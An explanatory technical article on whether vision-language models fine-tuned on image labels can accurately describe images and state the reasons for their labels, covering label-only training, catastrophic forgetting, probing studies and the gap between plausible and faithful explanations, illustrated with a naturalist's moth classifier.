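# Can fine-tuned vision-language models accurately describe the images they classify?

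## What is a fine-tuned image classifier being asked to describe?

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chat assistant that accepts photographs, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Developers can turn a VLM into an image classifier by training it further on pictures paired with class names, such as bird species or aircraft models. The classifier keeps at least some of its language ability, so a user can ask it what a picture shows, why it chose one class over another, or what separates the classes in general. If the answers were true, asking would be a very easy way to find out what a classifier has learned.

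Researchers check such answers by removing the image to see whether the answer changes, asking people to rate the answers, ranking pairs of answers, having a reader guess the class from the description alone, or editing the image to see whether the label changes. No study appears to have applied all of these tests to one classifier trained only on labels. Much of the evidence comes from related models, such as VLMs without that training or text-only language models, and how far it applies to such classifiers is a matter of judgement in each case.

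### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs have three parts. The first, the vision encoder, turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). In the common design, described in Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector. It then mixes information between the vectors, so the vector for a square showing part of a wing also contains some information about the rest of the image.

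The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take as input. It is often much smaller than the rest of the model. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model, the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that came before.

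*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen2.5-VL puts image vectors into the language model's context just as it does word vectors, so the language model receives a photograph as a run of extra tokens. Some newer designs also feed visual features into deeper layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine such models, including Qwen3-VL.

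A VLM classifies a picture by generating a label as text. The same network generates an explanation in the same way, but in response to a different question. Nothing in its design makes the explanation depend on whatever determined the label.

### Training on labels alone

Suppose a naturalist has 2,000 photographs of moths, each labelled A or B for two similar species. She fine-tunes a VLM on them, with no text beyond a fixed question and the label, and it reaches 90% accuracy on other photographs from the same collection. Species B has a pale band on the edge of the wing, which species A lacks, but most of the B photographs also show the moth on bark. When she asks the model why it labelled a photograph B, it writes "pale band".

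This kind of training is label-only fine-tuning: further training on images paired with class labels, with no descriptions or reasons. The clearest published case comes from Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, who rewrote standard image collections as the question "What type of object is in this photo?" followed by the class name. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

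loss = −log p(label | image, prompt)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, given the picture and the question. If a label takes more than one token, as "guinea pig" does, p is the product of the token probabilities and the loss is the sum of the token losses. For a moth of species B, a model that gives "B" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99.

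This formula has no term for a description, so whether a description is true or false cannot affect the loss. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model raises the probability. If bark predicts species B as well as the pale band does, a model that relies on bark and a model that relies on the band can end up with the same loss.

The method works well for making classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, from 22.8% to 85.7% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matches the 85.2% they got by training a classifier directly on the VLM's own vision encoder. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the official class names. The untuned model answered in its own words, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the official name. Its accuracy rose to 47.6% when they instead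 ranked all 1,000 names by the probability it gave them, correcting for names that are likely whatever the picture.

They also trained a model on short captions that GPT-4 had written around the class name. On a collection of flower photographs, this model scored 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for the label-trained one. A caption counted as correct if it contained the right name, so even this score doesn't measure whether the rest of the caption was true.

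For the ImageNet result, Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. Another common choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx. Training changes only B and A, which cut the number of trainable parameters for the language model GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

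Both methods leave the language model's original weights unchanged, which gives some reason to expect that the classifier can still describe pictures. But the connector or the added matrices change the inputs to those weights, so this isn't guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ImageNet labels alone made LLaVA worse at other questions about the same kinds of object.

### What 90% accuracy does and doesn't tell the naturalist

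A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how the tester puts the question. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with no special training for the task, on the same 625 ImageNet pictures under several protocols. It scored 99.62% when choosing among four options, with the three wrong ones picked at random. It scored 90.66% when the wrong options were classes that a strong conventional classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.69% when choosing from the full list of 1,000 names. The naturalist's model in the moth story chooses between two letters, so its 90% isn't comparable with any of these scores.

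The labels can also be wrong. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the pictures in 625 ImageNet classes, allowing several labels per picture. In 9.6% of the pictures, the annotators found objects from the ImageNet classes, but not the one in the original label. GPT-4o's accuracy across the whole relabelled set rose from 76.40% to 82.36% under the new labels. A test that scores descriptions against the official label will mark a true description of a mislabelled picture as an error.

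With those cautions, VLMs without special training are still uneven at telling similar categories apart. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose VLMs on ImageNet and on collections of flowers, pets and food, using five-option questions with deliberately difficult wrong answers. Of these, Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its vision encoder averaged 86.7% when it matched images to class names without the rest of the VLM. The best VLM, Qwen2-VL, came within 4.6 points of its encoder. So a VLM's answers can fail to reflect much of what its encoder picks up.

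The same team then varied the components of a LLaVA-style model. A better language model improved fine-grained classification and general visual question answering about equally. A better vision encoder mainly improved fine-grained classification, as did training the language model along with the connector during the early stage of training on captions. Ghosh and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap with Qwen2-VL to the amount of data it was trained on.

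Those 15 models date from 2023 and 2024. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, and found that every model became less accurate as the categories became finer. For example, InternVL3, an open model, scored 99.76% on multiple-choice questions such as whether an animal is a bird or an insect, but 61.18% on questions about species within one genus. The second task is roughly what an untrained model would have to do to tell the two moths apart.

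Fine-tuning closes much of this gap, though how much depends on the domain. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, VLMs trained on the relevant labels reached 85.60% on 200 bird species, against 93.10% for the best specialised bird classifier. The figures for aircraft models were 66.19% and 95.40%. Given these results, 90% on two moth species after fine-tuning is believable.

The naturalist's model is 90% accurate, but that doesn't show what it relies on. Suppose bark appears in 90% of the photographs of species B and 10% of those of species A. A model that ignored the moth and answered B whenever it saw bark, and A otherwise, would be right for 90% of each species, just like hers. Testing on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't show whether her model relies on the moth or the bark, so she may be tempted to ask it.

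### Three things one can ask for

The term self-description covers three different outputs, and the evidence that would confirm one of them may be useless for another.

An image description is the model's account of what is visible in one image, such as "a brown moth with a pale band on its wing, resting on bark". Anyone who can see the image can check whether the description is accurate.

A stated reason is the model's account of why it gave one image its label, such as "because of the pale band". Looking at the photograph can show that the band exists, but not that it affected the label, because that is a fact about the model.

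A rule statement is the model's account of what separates the classes in general, such as "B has a pale band and A does not". It can be read as a claim about moths, which an entomologist or a field guide could check, or as a claim about how the model sorts photographs, which has to be checked against a record of what the model does across many of them. In the moth example, the claim about moths is true, but the claim about the model may well be false. A stated reason can also be right for one photograph when the rule statement is wrong overall, for instance if the model usually relies on the bark but uses the band when the background is out of focus.

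### Accurate, plausible, faithful

Words like "good" and "convincing" blur three separate properties of an explanation. An explanation is accurate if it is true of the image or the classes. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it names what caused the model's label.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of the contrast between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They were writing about models that process text, but their definitions can be applied to images with little difficulty. Accuracy must be considered separately from both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with explanations in vision-language tasks, warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, since a correct argument may have nothing to do with how the model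 reached that answer.

The naturalist's "pale band" can be accurate but unfaithful. The band is on the wing and does separate the species, but if the model's label came from the bark, the answer misreports the cause. The answer's plausibility makes this worse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model arrived at it. They think this combination may be the worst case. In the milder moth case, the naturalist trusts her classifier, takes it to a meadow where the moths sit on leaves, and gets nonsense labels.

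An answer can be plausible but inaccurate. Suppose the two species have identical antennae, but the model writes that species B has more feathery ones. A reader who doesn't know these two species will probably believe it, because moth species do differ in their antennae.

A description can also be faithful and inaccurate. Suppose the model writes "B moths are the ones on bark", and it does rely on bark to assign its labels. The description is false about the species, because a B moth on a leaf is still a B moth. It is also implausible, and an entomologist would rate it poorly. Yet it is the most useful answer the naturalist could get, because she can learn from it that she needs better photographs.

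That last case is a problem for any test in which people grade explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions.

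Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure it that way rather than as a yes or no. If a model relied partly on the band but mostly on the bark, "pale band" would be an incomplete answer rather than simply a false one. Measuring the degree is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, points out that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. For the moths, the obvious proxy is to paint out the band, or swap the bark for a leaf, and see whether the label changes.

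## Does training on labels damage a model's ability to describe images?

Training on labels can make a VLM worse at other image tasks, including description. In published experiments, the loss ranges from unmeasurable to nearly total, depending on the model, which weights the training changes and how long it lasts. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network loses older abilities as it learns a new task because the same weights serve both. Most of the experiments measure forgetting with short questions that have a known answer. Few test free descriptions, so some of the conclusions below about descriptions are extrapolated from short-answer results.

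### Lost concepts and answering habits

If the naturalist asks her moth classifier to describe a photograph, it might write only "B". Training may have destroyed the model's ability to pick out wings, bark and pale bands. Or the model may still pick them out but answer every question with a letter, because it was trained on thousands of examples in which the right response to a moth was a single letter.

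*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In essential forgetting, the answer has the right form but the wrong content. In superficial forgetting, the answer has the wrong form, though the model may still have the knowledge. In one example, a model answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box because a later task trained it to locate objects. The paper argues that testers have to deal with superficial forgetting first, since it can hide knowledge the model still has.

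The simplest check is to rephrase the request. If the model answers "describe this photograph" with a letter but "write two sentences about the wings" with a sound description, it can still describe images. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that prompting made a large difference in text-only models. Under a chat-style prompt, models with extra training on a narrow domain seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they wrote code in which the answer was hard to find. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. A failed rephrasing is only weak evidence of damage, though, because a strong habit of answering with labels can persist under any wording.

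A probe avoids the wording problem. The tester freezes the model, collects its internal vectors for many images, and trains a simple linear classifier to predict a feature, such as the pale band, from those vectors. If the probe succeeds both before and after fine-tuning, the information is still in the vectors. Zhang and colleagues ran a probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B before any label training. It recovered the ImageNet class 77.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they ranked the class names. A good probe result therefore doesn't guarantee a good description, because the probe can find information that the model leaves out of its text.

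The tester can also train the model briefly on an unrelated task that calls for more varied answers. If the model can then describe images again without having seen any new examples of descriptions, the training on labels can't have erased that ability.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL only on robot movements lowered its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that guessed without seeing the picture would get about half of these questions right, so a score near zero mainly shows that the model had stopped answering yes or no. The paper concludes that the training overwrote visual features, but we can't tell from this score what the model could still see.

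### What ImageNet labels did to LLaVA

Training LLaVA on ImageNet labels raised its classification accuracy to that of its own vision encoder, CLIP, but made it worse at answering questions about the objects in the images. Zhang and colleagues measured this with ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 four-option questions about the objects in ImageNet pictures, such as which continent the animal comes from. Training on ImageNet labels alone lowered LLaVA's score from 38.0% to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

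That drop is odd, because the fine-tuned model was much better at recognising the objects. The untuned model scored 55.9% when the researchers told it the class name, so a lack of factual knowledge wasn't the main obstacle either. The fine-tuned model may have learned to name the object instead of answering the question, which would fit these numbers, but the researchers didn't test for this. Retraining the connector alone could cause such a habit by pushing the unchanged language model towards producing a class name.

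In *CARPE*, Lee, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a wider set of tests on an ImageNet-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B from the same team. By their scoring, ImageNet accuracy rose from 26.4% to 78.0%, but the gain didn't carry over to other image collections. Accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.9% on food photographs and stayed at 6.7% on flowers.

The losses on general benchmarks were uneven. The POPE score stayed at 85.9, so the model could still identify which common objects were present. MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 64.7% to 62.1%. The largest drops were on the two benchmarks that depend most on looking closely. CV-Bench, which covers counting, depth and spatial relations, fell from 46.0% to 37.9%, and MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse, fell from 63.0% to 56.6%. If free descriptions follow the same pattern, this model would still name the right objects but make more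 mistakes about their number, arrangement and finer details. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues didn't collect any descriptions.

### From birds to boots

*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on descriptions. The researchers trained three open VLMs on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds from the 200 species in the CUB200 dataset, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs, and telling the time from clock faces. After each task, they tested the model on eight benchmarks that were not part of the training.

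The bird task is close to the naturalist's set-up. Training used 5,994 photographs, each with 32 species names to choose from, and the only correct response was the letter of the right name. For one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, training all of the weights raised bird accuracy from 53.7% to 90.7% with no measurable loss in the average on the other benchmarks, which went from 76.4 to 76.5.

The next training stage was counting, and the average fell to 62.7. The researchers also asked for captions at each stage. The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After the counting stage, models with a retrained language model gave captions such as "There are 2 boots in this image". This is true, and the models evidently still recognised boots, but it is a poor description. After training on medical questions, which call for more varied answers, the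 captions returned to normal ("A pair of grey and orange knitted boots") and the average recovered to 73.9.

To see whether a habit explained the losses, Zhu and colleagues had the model caption 100 ordinary pictures and tracked how strongly it leaned towards numbers:

number bias = average over pictures of (1/T) Σₜ max p(number token | picture, caption so far)

Here T is the length of the caption in tokens, and the maximum is taken over 38 tokens such as "2" and "two". Across training steps and methods, the bias had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the average score on the other benchmarks. The bias rose sharply during training on counting and fell after training on the medical questions.

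The evidence of a habit is even clearer in Qwen2.5-VL. When the researchers trained only its language model, the bird stage cut its score on questions about documents, which need an answer in words, from 94.4 to 49.6. It lost only 2.4 points on SeedBench, where the answer is a letter. The counting stage then cut its bird accuracy from 93.8% to 0.0%, below the 3% or so expected from guessing among 32 options. Its bird accuracy was back at 91.5% by the end of the sequence, without training on any more bird photographs, so the model can't have lost the ability to tell the species apart.

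These results also show that the bird stage was harmless partly because of which model was used. Training all weights on birds alone lowered LLaVA-NeXT's average from 59.8 to 48.9 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 77.9 to 70.0. When the researchers trained only LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder and connector, the average fell to 8.2, and even bird accuracy fell, from 32.6% to 4.2%. After three more tasks, the average rose back to 55.0.

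A model's average benchmark score can stay flat while its captions change. The original LLaVA-OneVision captioned one photograph "A white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows." After its language model was fine-tuned on birds, it wrote "A bed with a white mattress and a blue pillow on it." None of the benchmarks used would have detected this difference. Both captions could be true of the same bed, though, and the researchers didn't score captions for accuracy. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) found that many rounds of further training reduced a VLM's accuracy by less than 2% but substantially changed which evidence its answers depended on.

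### What limits the damage

The effect of training depends heavily on which weights it changes. In each layer of the language model, self-attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately and writes the result back through an output matrix. Zhu and colleagues suspected that habits formed in this matrix, so they froze it and trained the rest of the feed-forward block. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the untuned LLaVA-OneVision. Those for five tasks are averages over three task orders.

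| Part trained | Bird accuracy, birds only | Other benchmarks, birds only | Average gain on each new task, five tasks | Other benchmarks, after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +37.0 | +0.1 | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +16.1 | −0.8 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +5.7 | 0.0 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +40.0 | 0.0 | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Self-attention only | +31.8 | +0.3 | +24.9 | −0.6 |
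| Feed-forward blocks | +36.4 | +0.3 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward, output matrix frozen | +36.5 | +0.3 | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Freezing the output matrix preserved nearly all of the learning and prevented most of the forgetting, which is stronger support for the habit explanation than the correlation alone. LoRA prevented less forgetting than its reputation suggests. When it was applied to the feed-forward blocks, the average after five tasks was 72.2, compared with 72.8 for ordinary training of the same blocks, and it reached only 80.6% on birds.

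Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, choose individual weights instead of whole parts. Before training, they give the weight from unit j to unit i a score:

S = ‖Jᵢ‖ · |Wᵢⱼ| · |hⱼ|

Jᵢ measures how strongly the model's output responds to unit i, Wᵢⱼ is the weight, and hⱼ is the incoming signal from unit j. The method freezes the weights with the highest scores and trains the rest.

One experiment used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training examples and five passes through them. Ordinary training of the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 16.3% to 89.7%, but cut the score on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, from 62.0 to 20.6. When only the lowest-scoring tenth of the weights were trained, ImageNet-R accuracy reached 88.8% and the GQA score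 fell only to 56.5.

Most of that protection seems to come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. On the smaller NVILA-Lite-2B, Hwang and colleagues compared choosing weights by their score with choosing them at random. The model averaged about 62 on six older benchmarks before training and 13.8 after they fully trained the language model's layers. It averaged 54.5 when they trained a random tenth of the weights and 56.6 when they chose the tenth by score. The score helped more when they trained half of the weights, with an average of 47.5 against 39.2 for a random half.

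Hwang and colleagues also found that forgetting grew as training reached earlier layers. But they always started from the last layer and worked back, so reaching earlier layers also meant training more of them. Their result therefore doesn't show that the early layers themselves caused the extra forgetting. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Zhu and colleagues, who got strong learning and much less forgetting by training the first 23 of 28 layers and freezing the last five.

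The length of training may matter too. Zhu and colleagues trained for a single pass through each task's data. In *CLSGen* (2026), a text-only language model trained only to classify had almost completely lost the ability to generate text after the 11th pass. A naturalist training a model on 2,000 photographs could easily make that many passes.

The other common remedy is to mix in general training data. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 1.28 million ImageNet labels with LLaVA's original 665,000 training conversations, the model still scored 84.4% on ImageNet and reached 49.8% on ImageWikiQA, compared with 38.0% for the untuned model. Label training can therefore help a model answer questions about objects, provided that its training also includes question answering. Lee and colleagues used one part ImageNet to seven parts conversation and raised LLaVA's average on seven general benchmarks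 from 68.6 to 69.7, but they also added new components to the model, so the gain can't be attributed to the mixture alone. In *TwinBrainVLA*, adding an equal share of general visual questions to the robot data didn't prevent the collapse.

Variety in the training text appears to matter more than length. Hwang and colleagues also trained NVILA on captions alone, and its score on reading text in photographs fell from 70.8 to 8.1. Chen and colleagues instead rewrote 10% of each task's data into four other styles, including short and long explanations, which substantially reduced superficial forgetting. However, another VLM generated most of that new text, so a classifier trained on it no longer learns from labels alone. Its explanations may imitate the other model's rather than reflect anything it learned from the labels.

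### Training more than once

A classifier undamaged by one round of training may still be damaged by the next. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. None of their runs used image labels. A single run, for instance on Welsh text or a style of drawing, did no detectable damage to the abilities they hadn't trained.

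The researchers trained the model on Welsh text and then on anime-style image generation. After both runs, its perplexity on general English, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen from 12.2 to 229.8, and it responded to an English prompt with only blank space. Yet its POPE accuracy was 87.3%, within half a point of its earlier score. The researchers scored POPE by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, which didn't require the model to write anything. A classifier scored the same way could score well even if it were unable to produce a sentence.

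The image run did not constrain the model's text output. When Colasurdo and colleagues repeated it with a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions, English perplexity ended at 13.5 and the model learned the drawing style equally well. Unlike the image run, label training does train the text output, but only on labels, so a similar penalty is reasonable to try. When Zhu and colleagues trained the feed-forward blocks of LLaVA-OneVision on counting, such a penalty kept the average at 75.3, compared with 72.2 without it.

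Without the penalty, a third run on medical text restored the model's English but not its Welsh. Perplexity on Welsh ended at 40.8, against 40.7 for a model never trained on the language, so the Welsh training had no measurable lasting effect. In Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, the bird species came back without further training.

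## Can a model put into words the details it uses to classify?

A classifier trained on labels can still write fluent English yet be unable to name the detail it relies on. Suppose the two moth species also differ in a slight bend along the edge of the wing that no field guide has a word for. Training on labels can make the model respond to the bend, but it doesn't connect the bend to any words. If the naturalist asks for a reason, the model has to use the vocabulary it already had, and may well write "pale band" instead.

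Experiments suggest that VLMs often fail to put into words details that lack a familiar name, and fail much less often with details that have one. Most of the models in these experiments were not trained on class labels.

### Following a detail through the model

To find out where a detail gets lost, researchers test the vectors at each stage: as they leave the encoder, as they leave the connector, and in each layer of the language model. The usual tool is a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that can check for forgetting. For a yes-or-no feature such as the pale band, it computes

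score = w · v + b

Here v is one of the model's internal vectors, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and a positive score means "band". The probe can only add up weighted entries of the vector, so if it works on new images, the vector already contained the feature in a simple form. To choose among many classes, the probe computes one score per class and picks the highest.

A probe on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B identified the species in flower photographs 96.2% of the time, while the best method Zhang and colleagues found for getting the untuned model to name the species reached 26.8%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled flowers.

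Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided this problem by comparing vectors directly. One task was to find which of four points in a photograph matched a point marked in another photograph of the same scene, taken in different light or from a different angle. Choosing the point with the most similar vector from an encoder called DINOv2 gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. A VLM built on the same encoder, with the encoder's weights unchanged, scored 17.0%, which is worse than guessing. Comparing vectors still worked on the connector's output and through most of the language model's layers, so the language model had the information but didn't use it. Fine-tuning the language model on such tasks generally helped more than fine-tuning the same number of weights in the encoder or connector.

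The 2025 paper *Blinded by Language* found a similar gap across a wider range of tests. VLMs were 10–15% less accurate than their own vision encoders at tasks such as recognising objects, but better at counting and at understanding relations between objects. The paper attributes part of the deficit to testing VLMs on written answers, where a formatting mistake can look like a failure of recognition. Formatting mistakes probably explain little of Fu and colleagues' result, because training extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task improved performance only slightly.

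VLMs lose some visual detail before it reaches the language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) reconstructed images from a VLM's vectors and found that the error rose from 0.2128 before the connector to 0.2443 after it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss in LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. On matching parts of objects across photographs, the original encoder scored 41.6, and the output of the retrained encoder and connector scored 36.9. The best of the many vectors inside the language model scored 46.1, so later processing can make a detail easier to extract again. But on a third of one benchmark's questions about artistic style, the language model contained the right information and the VLM didn't use it in its answer.

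In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 using only the labels from four image collections, including one of 23 skin diseases. On that collection, training the connector and language model together raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.07 to 0.49. A separate small network trained to identify the disease from the connector's output scored 0.31 before this fine-tuning and 0.25 after. Verma and colleagues concluded that the language model, not the connector, picks out the relevant features.

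Their results also show that a failed probe doesn't prove a detail is absent, although a successful one shows that it is present. The fine-tuned VLM scored 0.49 using the same connector output from which the separate network scored only 0.25, so that network must have missed information that was there. The same thing happened in the other three collections.

### Parts with names and parts without

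Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that VLMs tend to turn what is in an image into words and then reason with the words. This works for a bicycle pedal but not for a shape that has no name, which may explain why a language model can fail to use details that reach it.

The researchers tested the idea with matching tasks. The VLM received one image with a marked item and another with four marked items, and had to choose which of the four matched the first. In photographs, the items were parts of objects, which the researchers sorted by hand into those with a well-known name, such as a pedal, and those without one, such as the joint between the handlebars and the stem. Of two more tightly controlled versions, one compared ten common shapes with randomly generated squiggles, and the other compared celebrities the model could name with AI-generated faces.

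The model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. Shahgir and colleagues also estimated what information was available inside the model by comparing its internal vectors for the marked areas, without a trained probe, and choosing the most similar option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would give 25%, and the last column is for the layer that did best.

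| Items to match | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | Comparison of internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The squiggles provide the clearest evidence. The internal vectors were good enough for 86.1% accuracy, but the model's own answers were much less accurate, and reasoning in writing lowered its score by another 19.4 points. In one transcript, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B chose a squiggle because of its "roof-like" top, a description that Shahgir and colleagues consider a hallucination. So a model can write a false description of a shape even when its vectors distinguish that shape from others.

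The results on faces are weaker evidence. The gap between the vector comparison and the best answer was 8.4 points for unknown faces and 7.6 for celebrities, and the vector comparison did worse on unknown faces. Two of the smaller models also did not show the expected pattern on object parts, possibly because they did little better than guessing.

A VLM is more likely to name something correctly if its training data often pairs the thing with the word. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named 82.7% of pictures from ImageNet classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than 10 times. Its vision encoder's performance did not depend on how often a class appeared. VLMs also transcribe text almost perfectly but identify fonts poorly, which *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) attributes to training data that never describes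 fonts. Further training closed much of the gap for font family, size and colour, but not for font style.

A model can fail to describe a visual feature it has learned even when the right word is in its vocabulary. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes BAGEL, a model that can both draw and write. After training on images of a fictional badge, BAGEL drew the badge as a triangle but gave a wrong answer when asked about its shape in text. "Triangle" is an ordinary word, but the model hadn't connected it to that badge. Similarly, the moth classifier can have the word "band" in its vocabulary without connecting it to the feature it learned from the labels.

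### What changes when the model learns a name

The logit lens is a way to check whether an internal vector corresponds to a word. A language model's last step converts a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector a from an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(a))

Here, norm rescales the vector, W contains a row of weights for each token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Shahgir and colleagues applied the lens to the VLM Gemma3-12B as it processed an image of a star. Up to about layer 30, the most probable tokens were unrelated to the image. "Triangle" and "pointed" appeared next, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and later "five". For part of a squiggle, the lens gave "legs".

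They then measured how different the words for two items were. If A and B are the sets of most probable tokens for the two items, the distance is

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "five" and another gives "circle", "round" and "five", the two sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. From layer 4 on, distances were larger between familiar shapes than between squiggles, and larger between celebrities than between unknown faces.

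The researchers taught two small VLMs a name for each of ten squiggles. The training used pictures with one or two shapes and questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised matching shapes across images. Qwen3-VL-2B's matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% when the names were random strings such as "0QK2Z2", to 70.2% with human names, and to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects. Gemma3-4B started at 30.5% and did best with the random strings, at 65.1%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the logit-lens distances between squiggles also rose to about the same level as those between familiar shapes.

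This is close to what the naturalist does when she labels her moths A and B. The label names the whole moth but gives the model no words for the bend in the wing. A label can also make the description worse. After learning to call one squiggle a "brick", Qwen3-VL-2B matched it correctly but described it as "a stack of bricks, which is a rectangular block with a roof". This is only one transcript, but a classifier trained on real species names could make the same mistake by basing its description on the name instead of the photograph.

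### Better matching without better words

Shahgir and colleagues also trained the two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of images containing squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B then scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.4% on small mazes, although it had never trained on a maze. Accuracy fell to about 60% on the most complex squiggles and mazes, which was still about twice as high as before this training. Accuracy on photographs also rose, from 41.1% to 60.4% for unknown faces and from 32.4% to 38.1% for object parts without names.

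The model couldn't have done this by memorising names for particular shapes, because the test shapes were new. The logit lens also showed less distinct words for the squiggles in the model trained on matching than in the one that had learned ordinary names, even though the matching model was more accurate. The researchers conclude that it had learned to compare shapes visually, without first turning them into words.

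So fine-tuning can make a model better at using a visual detail without making it better at naming that detail. This may not hold for training on class labels, because these models trained on matching pairs of images. If it does hold, a rise in the moth classifier's accuracy from 60% to 90% would be no reason to expect better explanations.

Training on squiggles somewhat improved Qwen3-VL-2B's descriptions in a further test, which complicates the conclusion. The researchers showed the model pairs of computer-generated scenes and asked it to describe the subtle differences between them. A text-only model scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a list of the true differences. After the training, the average score rose from 4.5 to 5.1, and the share of answers scoring at least 8 rose from 24.7% to 33.1%. However, these scenes differed in things like colour, size and position, for which the model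 already had words, and the researchers did not ask it to describe the squiggles themselves.

### Evidence that images do become words

Other researchers have found readable words inside VLMs. In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2026) matched each vector leaving LLaVA's connector to the most similar word in the language model's input vocabulary. For a photograph of a man ironing clothes in a busy street, most of the matches were gibberish, but they included "person", "ironing", "clothes" and "streets". When the researchers replaced the photograph with the words "man, clothes, ironing, street", LLaVA gave much the same answer about what was unusual in the scene.

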